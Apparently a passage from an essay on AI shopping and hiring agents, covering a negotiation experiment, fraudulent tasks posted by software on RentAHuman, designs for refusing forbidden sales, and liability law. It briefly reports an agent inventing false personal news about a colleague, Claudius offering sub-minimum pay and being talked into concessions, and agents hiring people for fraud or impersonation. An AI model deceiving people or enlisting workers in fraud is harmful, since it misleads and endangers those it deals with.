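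The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had not been shown which model had acted for them, but they had seen the results of all four markets, so they had more information than an ordinary customer would.

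People have always differed in how well they haggle, and nobody in the experiment badly needed the money. On Satz's parameters, these deals score high only for weak agency, since each person depended on an agent whose quality they could not judge. The difference in model quality would matter more if the agents were negotiating a wage or the repayment of a debt. The person with the weaker model could not easily make up for it, because telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. A marketplace could give both sides the same model, much as a town could pay for Denis's lawyer when he sues a richer neighbour.

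One employee did not want to sell anything, so her agent offered a free day with her dog and wrote, "This isn't a purchase". Zelizer would call this relational work, because the wording marked the offer as a gift among a series of priced ones. Another employee asked for a friendly style of negotiation because the other side would be his coworkers. The agents could follow such wishes, but while arranging the day with the dog, one of them invented personal news about moving house. People usually learn about their colleagues from chatty messages, so a reader would have come to believe something false about a colleague.

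### Software that hires people

Agents can buy labour as well as goods. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software post tasks and pay people to do them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks listed there on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10.

Ninety-nine of the tasks came through channels built for software. A person can use these channels too, so this does not prove that an AI system decided to post the tasks. However, the busiest accounts often posted tasks less than a minute apart. Some tasks were ordinary, such as design work or a delivery in Barcelona. Others involved fraud, impersonation or fake interest on social media.

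Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and only one of those 52 was harmless. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling these ones. Anyone who knew the rules could also evade them by rewording a request. But the result suggests that the site could have caught the crudest abuse with little effort.

These tasks, such as impersonating somebody to deceive an employer, would be just as wrong if done as a favour, so Brennan and Jaworski could condemn them and keep their thesis. A separate problem is that workers could not tell whether a person or a program was hiring them, because the site labelled nearly all the posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel. Workers also saw only the description of the task, not its purpose.

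This ignorance also makes people less likely to call the police, which Roth expects them to do when someone tries to hire a killer. A worker who does one small errand may not report it because they don't realise that it is part of a fraud.

Ordinary labour law is also hard to apply to these offers. Claudius's offer of $10 an hour was obviously too low, but most tasks on RentAHuman pay a fixed sum, and $25 may be good pay for half an hour but very poor pay for a day. Some workers may get nothing. One of the researchers did a small task and sent proof along with an application, but the poster never accepted it or paid.

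### Four ways to refuse a sale

A designer can give an agent a fixed list of forbidden goods, make it check local law, make it ask the user, or let it judge for itself. Pepper spray is a good test of these designs because its legality varies from place to place. Texas lets adults carry a small can for self-defence, while in Britain it is a crime to possess one. Suppose two sisters, one in Texas and the other in Leeds, each ask their own agent to buy a can.

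| Design | In Texas | In Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list like OpenAI's | Refuses a lawful sale | Refuses |
| Check of local law | Buys | Refuses |
| Confirmation by the user | Buys | Buys if she says yes |
| Agent's own judgement of harm | Depends on its view of self-defence | Probably the same answer as in Texas |

OpenAI bars pepper spray everywhere "given legal restrictions in many jurisdictions", so the stricter countries in effect set the rule for customers elsewhere. A list leaves no room for argument, which matters because Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into many things. But it covers only what its writers thought of, and they could easily miss an obscure ban such as the one on onion futures.

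An agent that checks local law gives both sisters the correct legal answer, provided it applies the right law. Choosing the right law is harder if the sister in Texas wants to post a can to Leeds as a present. The agent also adopts each country's view of what people may sell. It would help a patient in Iran pay for a kidney but refuse the same request almost anywhere else, although the seller may be equally poor in both places. Someone who objects to kidney sales because of the seller's poverty will find this arbitrary. But if the agent refused in Iran too, its designers would be overruling Iranian law on behalf of patients and donors they had never consulted.

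Asking the user to approve a purchase works well against mistakes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched for some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, requires biometric approval, such as a face scan, for each payment, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). But approval is a poor defence against forbidden sales, because the parties to a repugnant transaction are willing by definition and the user will usually say yes. The engineer who proposed the onion contract would presumably have approved it, and only a bystander objected. Asking for approval would be more useful if the agent also told the sister in Leeds that she could be prosecuted.

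Of the four, only an agent's own judgement can handle cases nobody foresaw, such as a series of innocent-looking errands that add up to a fraud. It is also the least predictable. Models' answers about lives and money changed with the wording and language of the question, so two customers with the same request might get different answers. An agent that judged by harm alone would also have approved the onion contract.

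These strengths suggest using each method for a different task. The agent could check the law before any unfamiliar kind of deal, and keep a short fixed list for goods such as explosives, where one mistake could be fatal. It could also use its own judgement to refuse a legal sale when it saw signs of serious harm, but never to permit a sale that the law forbids. The designers would still have to decide what counts as serious harm, and people who disagree about surrogacy or kidney sales will disagree about that too.

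### Who is liable

Chargeflow reports that, as of November 2026, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK had been written specifically for purchases by AI agents. Older rules apply, and they do not fit together neatly. Suppose Priya, who lives in Ohio, tells her agent to spend at most $50 on ski gloves, and it buys a pair for $300.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains how US contract law might treat the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, software can probably bind its user to a contract that no person has reviewed. But the user may be able to cancel if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and the agent's provider cannot remove this protection in its terms of service. A confirmation screen therefore protects the provider as well as Priya, because she would have a weaker case for cancelling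 if she approved the $300 without reading the screen.

US law typically limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes, but it is unclear whether Priya's payment was unauthorised. If she had lent her debit card to a cousin who overspent, she would be liable for all the cousin's payments until she told the bank to stop accepting them. According to Chargeflow, regulators have not said whether the same rule applies to an AI agent. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for whatever an agent's provider does, but add no procedure for disputes.

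Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, quotes Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya, who said in June that liability was "wide open" and that companies were negotiating it among themselves. But companies cannot count on blaming the software. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy removes accountability for what it does. In September, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against using agents to escape blame, though he opposed new laws for now.

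The EU may get specific rules first. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed a regulation on how businesses treat consumers. Article 26, as Chargeflow describes it, would let people choose whether their agent must ask before every purchase, before some purchases (such as those above a set price) or never. Whatever the setting, a provider that earns money for proposing a contract would have to say so and get the user's confirmation. Priya would then learn that her agent takes a commission from the glove shop, but not that the shop's agent negotiates better than hers.

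The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, it would apply a year after entering into force, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had asked lawmakers in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* to clarify when a contract made by an agent is valid, but the proposal leaves that to national law.

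Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the EU proposal for relying on users to protect themselves. Companies could keep addictive features such as endless scrolling if they provided an off switch, and she fears a repeat of cookie banners. The same could happen with purchasing agents, because someone who has to approve every purchase, even a packet of batteries, may soon turn off approval requests.

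A US appeals court has also considered who is acting when an agent shops. Amazon had obtained an order to keep a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, off its site. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court lifted the order in August 2026 because the user, rather than Perplexity or its agent, accesses Amazon. The court stressed the limits of its ruling, which concerned laws against unauthorised access to computers. The ruling does not settle who is responsible for what the agent buys.

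Most of these rules deal with purchases that the user did not want, but in a forbidden sale the user may get exactly what she asked for. The sister in Leeds could hardly demand a refund by saying her agent had made a mistake, and she could be prosecuted for possessing the can. If Claudius had hired its security officer, the employee could have claimed the difference between $10 and the minimum wage under California law, whatever the two had agreed, and Claudius's owner would have had to pay for the agent's ignorance.

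The worker on RentAHuman who unknowingly helps with a fraud is in a worse position. The victim can probably identify the person who made the call or opened the account, while whoever ran the software may be abroad and known only by a username.
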